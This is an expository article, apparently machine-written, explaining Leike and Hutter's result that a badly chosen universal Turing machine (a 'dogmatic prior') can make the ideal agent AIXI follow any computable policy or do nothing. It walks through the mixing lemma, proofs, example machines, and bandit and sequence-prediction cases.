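# How a badly chosen universal Turing machine can make AIXI inert or arbitrary

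## What are AIXI, its universal prior and its reference machine?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Its initial beliefs depend on a universal Turing machine, which the theory does not specify. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of this machine makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small threshold. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, a property that had counted in AIXI's favour, and that the choice of machine can move an agent's score on a standard formal measure of intelligence almost from one end of the scale to the other.

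Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000 by extending a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor weighs every computable explanation of its data and favours those with short programs. Hutter gave this predictor actions to choose and a reward to maximise. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as an ideal rather than a design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as one, placing "Universal AI", the theory Hutter built around AIXI, at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and an explanation that takes ten bits on one machine may take ten thousand on another. The choice of machine therefore affects how much weight AIXI gives each explanation.

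### The agent, its environment and its rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite. The history h = a₁e₁a₂e₂… is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives an action π(h) for every history h, and a history is consistent with π if π would have taken each action in it.

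In Hutter's setting, an agent may need to remember its whole history to act well, and one wrong action may ruin all later rewards. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision, and often that the agent can recover from any mistake.

An environment ν gives a probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) to each string of percepts, given the actions. The double bar shows that ν assigns no probabilities to the actions themselves. Percepts may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends and gives no more reward. Shortfalls occur because AIXI's class of environments has to cover everything that a program can generate, and some programs stall and never print another percept. No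 algorithm can weed out all such programs, so the class keeps them. Formally, it consists of the lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below with estimates that never decrease. Two very simple members are important in the proofs: heaven, which gives reward 1 forever, and hell, which gives reward 0 forever.

An agent that runs forever could collect infinite reward under many different policies, which would leave nothing to compare. So the theory multiplies the reward of step t by a discount factor γₜ ≥ 0, chosen so that all the factors together have a finite sum. Γₜ stands for the weight that remains from step t on, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

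V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [γₜ·r + Γₜ₊₁·V(π, ν, hae)],

where a is the action π(h), the sum runs over all possible next percepts e, and r is the reward in e. In words, value is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the total weight that is left. (Once no weight is left, the value is 0 by convention.) The division keeps values between 0 and 1: as long as some weight remains, every policy has value 1 in heaven and 0 in hell. V(π, ν), without a history, is the value at the start.

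With geometric discounting at rate 0.9 (γₜ = 0.9ᵗ), a policy that earns 1 in each of the first ten steps and nothing afterwards has value 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The alternative is a finite lifetime m, with weight 1 on each step up to m and 0 afterwards. Value is then the average reward per remaining step, so a policy that earns 1 in thirty steps of a hundred-step lifetime and nothing in the others starts with value 0.3.

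Because of discounting, if two policies agree for the first k steps, their values at the start differ by at most Γₖ₊₁/Γ₁ in any environment, a fact Leike and Hutter use repeatedly. The policies earn the same expected reward up to step k, so their values can differ only by the discount weight on later steps. At a discount rate of 0.9, this bound falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, so anyone who can dictate how the agent acts for those 44 steps fixes its value to within 0.01.

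### The universal mixture, from weights and from a machine

AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It begins with a universal prior, which gives every environment ν in the class a weight w(ν) > 0, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

taken over the whole class. The word "universal" here requires only that no weight is zero. If an algorithm can approximate the weights from below, it can do the same for ξ, and ξ is then itself a member of the class. This sounds like a formality, but it means that one can build new environments that use ξ as a component.

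Experience shifts the weights by Bayes's rule. After history h, the posterior weight w(ν | h) is the prior weight w(ν) times the probability that ν gave to the percepts so far, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. Because expectations are linear in the probabilities, the value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the separate environments under the posterior weights:

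V(π, ξ, h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

As long as future rewards count at all, the value of every policy under ξ therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 after every history h. This is because ξ gives positive weight to an environment that produces the percepts of h whatever the agent does and then gives reward 1 forever, and to another that produces the same percepts and then gives reward 0 forever.

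The weights come from the reference machine U, a universal Turing machine that can run any other machine's programs after reading a code word that identifies that machine. The theory uses monotone machines, which read input and write output in one direction only, so they never change a symbol they have written. One common formula is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program with which U identifies ν in a list of all the environments. An environment with a ten-bit description gets weight 1/1024, and one that needs thirty bits gets about a billionth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a prior of this kind the natural choice, and adds that for some universal priors AIXI never converges to optimal action.

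There is a second recipe that does not mention weights at all. Give U the agent's actions on one tape and an endless run of coin flips, as its program, on another. Then ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that the output of U begins with e₁…eₜ. A random tape starts with a particular string p with probability 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of p, so

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make U print these percepts in response to these actions, leaving out any program that merely extends another one on the list.

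The two recipes can produce different numbers for a given machine, but Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that they define the same family of mixtures. To get from a machine U to weights, we group its programs by code word, since every program that makes U print anything starts with the code word of some machine Tᵢ. This turns the sum over programs into a weighted sum over machines, in which a code word of ℓ bits contributes weight 2^(−ℓ). To get from weights to a machine, we split each weight into powers of one half and assign code words of the matching lengths, which is possible because the weights add up to at most 1. The new machine runs Tᵢ whenever its tape starts with one of Tᵢ's code words.

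Wood and colleagues gave this proof for sequences without actions. Leike and Hutter rely on it for environments, with the actions as an extra input. So any set of positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below corresponds to some reference machine, and choosing such a prior means choosing a machine.

### AIXI, and why no program computes it

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ, which means that after every history it attains the highest value any policy can attain in ξ. Such a policy always exists, because there are finitely many actions and percepts and the discount factors have a finite sum. When actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take any of them, so a reference machine can have more than one AIXI.

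Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program computes AIXI, whatever the reference machine. If a program did, we could write an environment μ that runs it alongside the agent. μ would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program prescribes, but a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This μ would be computable, so it would have some positive prior weight w(μ).

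When AIXI acts in μ, it earns nothing. AIXI learns from experience how much its own policy is worth, so its estimate of its future reward approaches 0 and at some step falls below w(μ). Deviating at that step would be worth 1 in μ. Since μ predicted every percept so far with certainty, its posterior weight is at least w(μ), so deviating is worth at least w(μ) in the mixture. That is more than AIXI expects from following the program, so AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it follows the program.

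For one fixed finite lifetime, only finitely many histories count, so a lookup table can hold the right action for each. In that case the theorem concerns the rule that takes any lifetime m and returns the policy for it. With value as defined above, an algorithm can also compute a version of AIXI that is always within some small ε of the optimum, but only in the limit. Its successive answers settle on the right one without any signal that they have settled.

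### The mixing lemma

Bad priors are easy to make because of a lemma whose proof takes one line in Leike and Hutter's paper. Let ξ be a universal mixture with weights w that an algorithm can approximate from below, and let ρ be any environment in the class. Take rational numbers q > 0 and q' ≥ 0 with q + q' ≤ 1. Then

ξ' = qξ + q'ρ

is again a universal mixture.

To prove it, one writes down the new weights. Every environment other than ρ gets w'(ν) = q·w(ν), and ρ gets w'(ρ) = q·w(ρ) + q'. The weighted sum of all environments under w' is exactly qξ + q'ρ. All the new weights are positive, because q and the old weights are. They add up to at most q + q', hence to at most 1. And since q and q' are rational, an algorithm that approximates the old weights from below can approximate the new ones too. ∎

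The number q can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is positive. Leike and Hutter illustrate this with an environment ν in which taking action α first leads permanently to heaven and taking action β first leads permanently to hell. They set ξ' = 0.999ν + 0.001ξ. In this mixture, a policy that starts with α has a value above 0.999 and one that starts with β has a value below 0.001, whatever they do later. AIXI with this prior therefore starts with α. But ξ' is as universal as ξ. The class also contains the opposite environment, where α leads to hell and β to heaven. If its weight was 1/8 under ξ, it is 0.000125 under ξ', which is still positive.

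Suppose the opposite environment is the true one. AIXI takes α and receives reward 0. This reward is impossible under ν, so ν's posterior weight drops to zero at once, and the remaining weights have the same proportions as they would have had under ξ. The update is correct but comes one step too late, because the agent is already in hell.

One machine that produces nearly this prior starts by reading the first ten bits of its program. If all ten are ones, it runs the rest of the tape on the original machine U. Otherwise it simulates ν. Ten random bits are all ones with probability 1/1024, so the machine's mixture is (1023/1024)ν + (1/1024)ξ. The machine is universal because it can run every program that U can run, with ten ones added to the front.

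Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved a related, more general result than the lemma. For sequences, a weighted mixture of all universal mixtures is also a universal mixture, so averaging the priors of all the machines produces the prior of another machine.

### Why a predictor recovers from a bad machine and AIXI may not

For sequence prediction, the choice of machine has a limited effect. If a program of |p| bits generates an infinite binary sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about 1.4·|p| errors over the whole sequence, a bound that Leike (2016) derives in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a compiler of some fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most that length to |p|. A compiler of 1,000 bits raises the bound by about 1,400 errors in total, however long the sequence runs. The bound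 is limited in this way because a universal prior M assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any rival assigns it. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states this as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ))·ρ(x) for every string x and every lower semicomputable ρ. For this reason, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for all machines. But the constant can be enormous. Young notes that a sufficiently poor machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large, and Leike notes that no guarantee for a finite stretch of data holds across all machines.

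AIXI has no such guarantee, because its actions affect what it observes. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but in general it does not learn what would have followed from actions it never takes, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for it. For example, a lever might give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, and the prior might assign the first environment probability 0.001 and the second 0.999. For an observer watching someone else pull the lever, each reward multiplies the odds on the first environment by nine, so four rewards in a row raise its probability to about 0.87. Now suppose an agent with discount rate 0.9 chooses at each step between the lever and a sure reward of 0.5. One pull lowers its expected value by about 0.04, while the most it could gain from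 what it learns is less than 0.0004. It therefore takes the sure reward, learns nothing about the lever, and makes the same choice at every later step. If the first environment is the true one, the agent gives up an average of 0.4 per step forever.

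## How can a reference machine make AIXI follow any chosen policy?

AIXI does not learn what would have followed from actions it never takes, and whoever chooses its reference machine can exploit this. Suppose only two environments are possible. In both, the agent can press a button or leave it alone, and leaving it alone gives a small reward ε every step. Pressing the button leads permanently to heaven in one environment and permanently to hell in the other. If the hell environment is more than 1/ε times as probable as the heaven environment, AIXI never presses the button.

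Let p be the probability of the heaven environment. Pressing the button now is worth p, since it brings reward 1 forever with probability p and 0 forever otherwise. Never pressing it is worth ε. Odds above 1/ε mean that p is below ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so never pressing is better. Pressing later does not help, because its value lies between p and ε. This holds at any discount rate.

With ε = 0.01 and odds of 150 to 1, pressing the button is worth 1/151, or about 0.0066, and leaving it alone is worth 0.01. Both environments give a reward of 0.01 for leaving it alone, so receiving that reward never changes the odds. If the heaven environment is the true one, the agent collects 0.01 per step forever when it could have had 1.

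The agent is not obviously making a mistake here, since pressing the button is a bad bet at odds of 150 to 1. Those odds came from the reference machine, not from anything in the world. Under the weights 2^(−K(ν)), a machine gives odds of 256 to 1 in favor of the hell environment if its shortest program for that environment is eight bits shorter than its shortest program for the heaven environment.

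The example leaves out almost all of AIXI's class of environments. A universal prior also gives weight to environments where the button gives a reward only on the tenth press, or where leaving it alone stops earning reward after a while. A general result has to account for all of these environments at once, and has to cover policies more complicated than leaving a button alone. Leike and Hutter prove such a result by building the punishing environment from the universal mixture itself.

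### The dogmatic prior theorem

Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any positive number. Leike and Hutter proved that there is a universal mixture ξ' in which π(h) is the only optimal action for every history h that is consistent with π and has V(π, ξ, h) > ε.

They call the prior behind ξ' dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI follow π as if it were an ideology. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites this prior as the notable example of a bad universal prior.

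The theorem holds for any original mixture ξ, however sensible. The condition V(π, ξ, h) > ε depends on the future reward that ξ predicts for π after h, so low past rewards matter only if they lower that prediction. Because π(h) is the only optimal action, how AIXI breaks ties doesn't matter. The theorem does not cover histories in which the agent has already departed from π, but an agent with this prior does not depart from π until its expected future reward has fallen to ε or below.

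### The punishing environment and the mixture

The proof uses an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π and turns into hell at the first deviation. Formally, ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) equals

- ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), if every action up to step t agrees with π;
- ξ(e₁…eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁…aₖ₋₁), if aₖ is the first action that differs from π and every percept from step k on is a fixed one with reward 0;
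- 0 in all other cases.

In the second case the probability stops shrinking at step k, because from then on ν produces the zero-reward percept with certainty.

This ν must belong to AIXI's class, so an algorithm must be able to approximate its probabilities from below. Because π is computable, the algorithm can first run π on the history to check whether and where the agent deviated. It can then approximate the relevant probability under ξ, because ξ is also in the class.

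The dogmatic mixture is

ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is a universal mixture by the mixing lemma, with q = ε/2 and q' = ½. The two coefficients sum to (1 + ε)/2, which is at most 1 when ε ≤ 1. If ε ≥ 1, there is nothing to prove, because no value exceeds 1. The lemma also requires rational coefficients, so if ε is irrational, we replace it with a slightly smaller rational number, which makes the result slightly stronger.

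The odds of ν to ξ in this mixture are ½ to ε/2, or 1/ε to 1. This is the same ratio as in the button example, with ν replacing the hell environment and the whole of ξ replacing the heaven environment.

### Why the agent cannot learn its way out

Let h be a history consistent with π, and write ξ(h) for the probability that ξ gives to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. Since ν copies ξ along π, we have ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of the ν component after h is therefore

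½·ν(h) / ξ'(h) = ½·ξ(h) / (½·ξ(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε),

and the ξ component has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). The history has cancelled out of the formula. Whatever the agent observes while it follows π, and however long it observes it, these two weights stay where they were at the start.

The agent does learn in other respects. Each percept shifts the weights of the separate environments within ξ, and shifts them in exactly the same way inside the copy ν. The agent's predictions are also as good as before. Along π, ξ'(h) is always (1 + ε)/2 times ξ(h), so the probability of the next percept, given the past, is the same under the dogmatic prior ξ' as under the original prior ξ.

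### The two inequalities

It remains to compare the action that π prescribes with all others. Write V(σ, ξ', ha) for the value, after history h, of taking action a and then following some policy σ. Since values in a mixture are averages under the posterior weights,

V(σ, ξ', ha) = 1/(1 + ε) · V(σ, ν, ha) + ε/(1 + ε) · V(σ, ξ, ha).

The mixture ξ already contains ν, so ν's total weight is slightly more than the formula shows. The argument still holds because it relies only on the split into two components and the fact that no value exceeds 1.

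Let α be the action π(h), and suppose V(π, ξ, h) > ε. If the agent takes α and continues with π, it gets the same expected reward in ν as in ξ. The average of two equal numbers is that same number, so

V(π, ξ', hα) = V(π, ξ, h) > ε.

The best policy that starts with α is worth at least this much.

Now let β be any other action. It leads to hell in ν, so the first term is 0 whatever the agent does afterwards. What is left is

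V(σ, ξ', hβ) = ε/(1 + ε) · V(σ, ξ, hβ) ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

So α is worth more than ε and every other action is worth less than ε, which makes α the only optimal action. ∎

The second inequality holds even if β leads immediately to maximum reward forever in every environment that doesn't punish leaving π, so the proof doesn't require examining individual environments.

### An agent that does nothing

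Suppose ε = 0.01 and π is the policy "do nothing", which always chooses the same idle action. Under ξ, doing nothing has value 0.3 after the history so far, and the best alternative has value 0.9. AIXI with the original prior would take the alternative.

The dogmatic mixture is ½ν + 0.005ξ. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.5/0.505, or about 0.9901, for ν and about 0.0099 for ξ. These weights give the following values.

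| Next action | Value in ξ | Value in ν | Value in ξ' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and continue to | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take the best alternative | 0.9 | 0 | 0.0089 |

Doing nothing has more than thirty times the value of the alternative. Further experience may convince the agent that the alternative would bring a reward of nearly 1 at every step if there were no punishment. But that would raise the alternative's value in ξ' to at most 0.0099, so the agent would continue to do nothing.

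This case doesn't require such a lopsided prior. With ε = 0.25, the odds of ν to ξ are only 4 to 1, and deviating is worth at most 0.2. That is still less than 0.3, so the agent stays idle. The more reward the agent expects from following π, the less weight a dogmatic prior must put on punishment to keep it doing so.

The punishment need not last forever either, because a long enough stretch of zero reward has nearly the same effect. Suppose the agent discounts at rate 0.9 and ν pays reward 0 for only 44 steps after a deviation. Those steps account for more than 99 percent of the discount weight, so deviating is worth at most 0.0097 in ν, even if every later reward is maximal. With ε = 0.01, the value of deviating in the mixture is then at most about 0.02. Leike and Hutter's permanent hell makes the value of deviating in ν exactly 0, which shortens the proof.

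### What the machine looks like

The theorem is stated for a mixture, and some reference machine produces that mixture because mixtures correspond to machines. Leike and Hutter do not write this machine out, but it is easy to build. Let U be the original reference machine, and take ε = 1/128, which is slightly less than 0.01. The new machine U' handles a program in one of three ways, depending on how the program begins.

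- If the program starts with a 0, U' runs the rest of it on U, but checks each action first. It computes the action that π would take after the history so far. If the agent's action is the same, U' passes it on to U and prints the percept that U prints. At the first mismatch, U' abandons the program, and from then on it answers every action with reward 0.
- If the program starts with eight ones, U' runs the rest of it on U without any checks.
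- If the program starts with a 1 but has a 0 somewhere in the next seven places, U' prints nothing.

Every program p of the old machine now occurs twice. With a 0 in front, it has weight 2^(−1−|p|) and comes with the punishment. With eight ones in front, it has weight 2^(−8−|p|) and comes without. Adding up the weights of all programs that print a given string of percepts gives

ξ' = ½ν + (1/256)ξ,

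which is the dogmatic mixture for ε = 1/128.

On this machine, preferring short programs means expecting punishment for deviating from π. As long as the agent has followed π, each program that explains its observations without this punishment has a counterpart that includes it, explains them equally well, and is seven bits shorter. The agent therefore applies Occam's razor correctly when it concludes that it should keep following π.

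A random tape has a 127/256 chance of holding a program that prints nothing. Before the first step, these programs add a chance that no percept ever arrives, which lowers the value of every action by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The first percept rules these programs out. In their proof of the correspondence, Wood and colleagues require a universal machine to print nothing on any tape that does not begin with one of its code words. Young proved that this requirement is unnecessary, so a designer could also use those tapes.

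U' is universal in the usual sense, which requires that a machine can run every other machine's programs after a code word. It meets this requirement because it can run every program of U with eight ones in front. This is the strictest of three senses of universality that Young distinguishes. The weakest requires that a machine can print every finite string, given a suitable program. The middle one requires that the machine's mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other machine's mixture gives it. Young shows that the middle sense is strictly stronger than the weakest, and that the usual sense is strictly stronger than the middle one.

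Only the subroutine of U' that computes π depends on the policy. For "do nothing" this subroutine is trivial, since U' only has to check whether each action is the idle one. A policy that plays chess or imitates a particular person's decisions would need a longer subroutine, but the rest of the machine would be the same.

### Matching the value of any policy

The theorem guarantees that AIXI follows π as long as π's expected future reward stays above ε. Setting this threshold low enough gives a result about AIXI's value without that condition. Leike and Hutter's first corollary is that for any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ' such that every AIXI for ξ' has a starting value within ε of π's in every environment, computable or not.

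In the proof, AIXI copies π for long enough that the remaining steps hardly count. Let k be a number of steps after which less than a fraction ε of the discount weight is left. If AIXI and π agree for k steps, their starting values are within ε of each other. At a discount rate of 0.9 and with ε = 0.01, 44 steps are enough.

The next step is to choose a second small number δ as the threshold in the theorem. It must be positive and lie below V(π, ξ, h) for every history h that the agent might face in its first k steps. Such a δ exists because each of these values is positive, like every value under ξ, and there are only finitely many such histories, so the smallest value is positive too. With two possible percepts, for example, following π for 44 steps involves 2⁴⁴ − 1 different decision points, or about 18 trillion.

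The dogmatic prior with threshold δ now makes AIXI take the action π(h) at each of these points. This includes histories in which every reward so far has been 0. The expected future reward may be tiny by then, but it is still above δ. What AIXI does after step k is open, but it can change the value by less than ε. ∎

The same argument works for policies that are not computable, although the corollary does not mention them. For any policy π, a computable policy can look up π's actions for the first k steps in a finite table and then repeat one fixed action forever. A dogmatic prior for this computable policy makes AIXI agree with π for the first k steps, and the bound on the difference in value follows as before.

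The argument works whether π is good or bad. The right machine can make AIXI copy a brilliant policy, including, for any chosen number of steps, the policy of AIXI with a different reference machine. The result is therefore better described as arbitrariness than as stupidity. If we know that an agent is an AIXI but don't know its machine, we know almost nothing about how it will act in the steps that matter most to its value.

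### With a finite lifetime, every policy is an AIXI

When the agent has a finite lifetime m, AIXI can match any policy π exactly, because a finite table can hold all of π's decisions up to step m. For each π there is a universal mixture ξ' under which π's action is the only optimal one at every step of the agent's life, for all histories consistent with π. The rest of the proof is the same as before, with m in place of k.

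Suppose an agent lives for three steps, with two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step. Its policy makes one decision at the first step, one for each of the two percepts it may have received by the second, and one for each of the four sequences of two percepts it may have received by the third. These seven decisions have two options each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to behave. For each of them, there is a reference machine that makes it the only optimal one.

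If AIXI's rewards count forever, no reference machine can make it match a computable policy π exactly. It will sooner or later depart from π in the environment that gives reward only for leaving π, as in the proof that no program computes AIXI. The threshold in the condition V(π, ξ, h) > ε can therefore be made as small as one likes but not removed, because an agent that receives too little reward for too long will eventually leave π.

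### Reweighting each environment separately

The 2015 proof requires ξ to be in the class, because ν copies ξ and must also be in the class. AIXI's class contains its own mixture, but many smaller classes do not. For example, a mixture of two environments is generally neither of the two. Leike therefore reworked the proof in 2016 so that it no longer requires the mixture to be in the class.

The new version makes a punishing copy of each environment separately. For every ν in the class, let ρ_ν be the environment that behaves like ν as long as the agent follows π and pays reward 0 forever after a deviation. The dogmatic prior leaves each environment a fraction ε of its old weight and moves the other 1 − ε to its copy. If ρ is the average of all the copies under the old weights, the new mixture is

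ξ' = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ.

If the old weights add up to 1, so do the new ones, whereas the earlier construction left some of the weight unused. The corresponding change to the machine U' makes it run the checked version of U on every tape that does not start with the eight ones. The checked programs then have weight 255/256 and the unchecked ones 1/256.

While the agent follows π, every environment agrees with its copy, so ξ and ρ give the same probability to every history consistent with π. Their posterior weights therefore stay at ε and 1 − ε. The action that π prescribes has value at least V(π, ξ, h), which is more than ε by assumption. Any other action has value at most ε, because ρ gives no reward once the agent deviates from π.

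A class of four environments shows the reweighting at work. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be two ordinary environments with weights 0.6 and 0.2, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be their punishing copies, with weights 0.15 and 0.05. The copy of a copy is the copy itself, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ lose nothing. With ε = 0.01, the new weights are

- 0.006 for ν₁ and 0.002 for ν₂;
- 0.744 for ρ₁ and 0.248 for ρ₂.

Suppose the agent follows π and sees percepts that are ten times as probable in ν₂ as in ν₁, and also ten times as probable in ρ₂ as in ρ₁. The probability that the agent is in ν₂ or its copy rises from 25 percent to about 77 percent, but the probability that it is in one of the two environments without punishment stays at 0.8 percent.

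The four environments here do not depend on universal Turing machines, and the same construction works for any class that contains the punishing copies. Leike therefore extends the conclusion beyond AIXI. Any Bayesian agent can be given a dogmatic prior if the environments in its class can trap it permanently and the prior can be reweighted freely.

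## What does such an agent do in ordinary tasks, and when does it break away?

A dogmatic prior is guaranteed to keep AIXI on the policy π only while V(π, ξ, h) stays above ε. This value is the expected reward from π under the original mixture ξ. Since ξ and ξ' agree along π, it is also the reward the agent expects from following π forever. The actual reward can be different. The agent therefore stays on π as long as it expects more than ε, even if it is about to earn nothing. If it expects almost nothing, it may leave, even when π would have earned it a lot.

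### What the agent learns by obeying

A wrong forecast for π does not last. For every true environment μ in the class,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history h grows while the agent follows π in μ. Hutter proved in 2005 that this gap shrinks to zero on average, and Leike strengthened the result to convergence with probability 1. It holds because μ is one of the environments in ξ, so ξ gives every string of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor with this property comes to agree with μ about the whole future course of events under π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the two values can differ by no more than the predictions do.

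This on-policy convergence does not extend to better policies that the agent never tries, like pulling the lever in the earlier example.

Actual rewards can therefore keep the agent following π. Suppose the true value of π in μ never falls below some positive number c. From some step on, the agent's forecast of that value stays above c/2, and the finitely many forecasts before that step are all positive. If μ is deterministic, the agent can meet only one history while it follows π, so some ε lies below every forecast along it. The dogmatic prior with that ε makes AIXI follow π forever in μ. If μ involves chance, the lowest forecast varies between histories, but one can still choose ε so that the agent follows π forever with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The choice of ε depends on μ, because for any fixed ε there are environments where π earns less than ε.

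### When the agent leaves

Once the value the agent expects from following π drops below ε, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will follow π, but it may still do so for a while. Leaving π is worth 0 in the punishing environment ν, so under ξ' it is worth ε/(1 + ε) times the most the agent could expect from leaving under ξ. If that maximum is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, leaving is worth about 0.005, and the agent follows π at least until the value it expects from π falls to that level.

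Laplace's rule, a much simpler predictor than ξ, illustrates how long this can take. After n steps, of which s gave a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0, the estimated chance of a reward at each later step is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If π never gives a reward, this estimate falls to 0.01 after 98 steps and 0.005 after 198. So an agent using this rule would go through about two hundred steps of zero reward before leaving could look better than staying.

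If following π continues to yield no reward, AIXI eventually deviates from it, by an argument similar to the proof that no program computes AIXI. Some environment in the class matches the true one as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 1 at every step after the agent deviates. Following π never produces evidence against that environment, so the value of deviating stays above some positive bound while the value of following π forever goes to zero.

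After the agent's first deviation, the dogma permanently stops affecting its choices, because every later action is worth 0 in ν and so ν no longer changes how the actions rank. From then on, the agent chooses as an AIXI with the original mixture ξ would choose after the same history. An agent whose policy always yields a little reward never deviates.

### Guessing one bit in three

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives reward 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Some computable policy guesses one bit in three correctly. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI does the same, although guessing by coin toss would be right half the time.

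If the sequence is 001001001… and the policy always guesses 1, then at a discount rate of 0.9 the policy's true value moves between about 0.30 and 0.37 in each three-step cycle, far above an ε of 0.01. The agent can infer the correct bit from each reward, so it soon foresees that its next two guesses will earn nothing and the third will earn 1. It still guesses 1 because it expects hell if it guesses 0.

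An agent with a horizon of one step, which counts only the next reward each time it acts, escapes this. Hutter showed in 2005 that such an AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter comment that no threat of hell can deter an agent this hedonistic. This is incomplete, because ν gives reward 0 at the step of the deviation, and even this agent counts that reward. The agent can still deviate because a wrong guess also gives reward 0 at that step. When it learns that π is about to receive no reward, its forecast of π's reward falls below ε, and it has no later rewards to protect.

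The agent makes at most 1/w mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the true environment, in which the sequence is deterministic. The correct guess always has an expected reward of at least w, because the true environment predicts that reward with certainty and never loses posterior weight. The agent therefore guesses wrong only when the wrong guess has an expected reward at least as high. When that reward doesn't come, the part of the mixture that predicted it drops out, removing at least w of the total prior weight. Since the total is at most 1, this can happen at most 1/w times.

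For an environment with weight 1/1024 under ξ, the bound is 1,024 mistakes. The dogmatic mixture with ε = 0.01 multiplies the weight by 0.005, which raises the bound to 204,800. So a bad machine can still cause this agent to make many mistakes, but the number is finite.

### A poor arm and a closed loop

In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine, each of which pays with a fixed probability that the agent does not know. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any arm that pays at all. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.05, arm B pays 1 with probability 0.95, and the policy π always pulls A. With ε = 0.01, the agent never estimates the value of pulling B above 0.0099, while its estimate for A approaches 0.05. In 1,000 pulls it collects about 50, whereas always pulling B would collect about 950.

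The agent stops pulling A only if bad luck lowers its forecast for A far enough. If Laplace's rule again stands in for ξ, the forecast falls to 0.01 when the first 98 pulls all pay nothing. This has a probability of about 0.66 percent, and the chance that the forecast first falls that low at some later time adds very little, so more than 99 percent of such agents pull A forever. If A paid with probability 0.1 instead, the chance of 98 failures at the start would be only about 1 in 30,000.

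A horizon of one step does not help here. The agent expects a reward of about 0.05 from its next pull of A and at most 0.0099 from its next pull of B, so it stays with A. The short horizon helped with sequence prediction because obeying sometimes gave exactly zero reward.

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI repeating any loop in such a process that yields some reward. The value AIXI expects from continuing must stay above ε at every point of the loop, so a high average reward is not enough. Suppose that a loop's only reward is 1, given once per round, and that the discount rate is 0.9. The value of continuing is lowest just after the reward, when it is about 0.0108 for a loop of 23 steps and 0.0096 for a loop of 24. Once the agent has learned when the reward comes, an ε of 0.01 is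 low enough for the 23-step loop but not for the 24-step one, although both average more than 0.04 reward per step. A longer loop requires a prior with a smaller ε.

### Why a mixture without traps can help

AIXI stays in the loop even if the true environment has no traps and the agent could leave, explore and return. It stays because its mixture includes environments in which leaving leads to a trap. Ruling out these traps requires restricting the mixture.

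A Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other, so it can recover from any mistake. Hutter proved in 2005 that a Bayesian agent whose mixture contains only ergodic processes with finitely many states learns to act optimally in all of them, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With a discount rate of 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99 percent of that weight, however old the agent is. With discount weights γₜ = 1/t², the next 99t steps or so carry 99 percent, so the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

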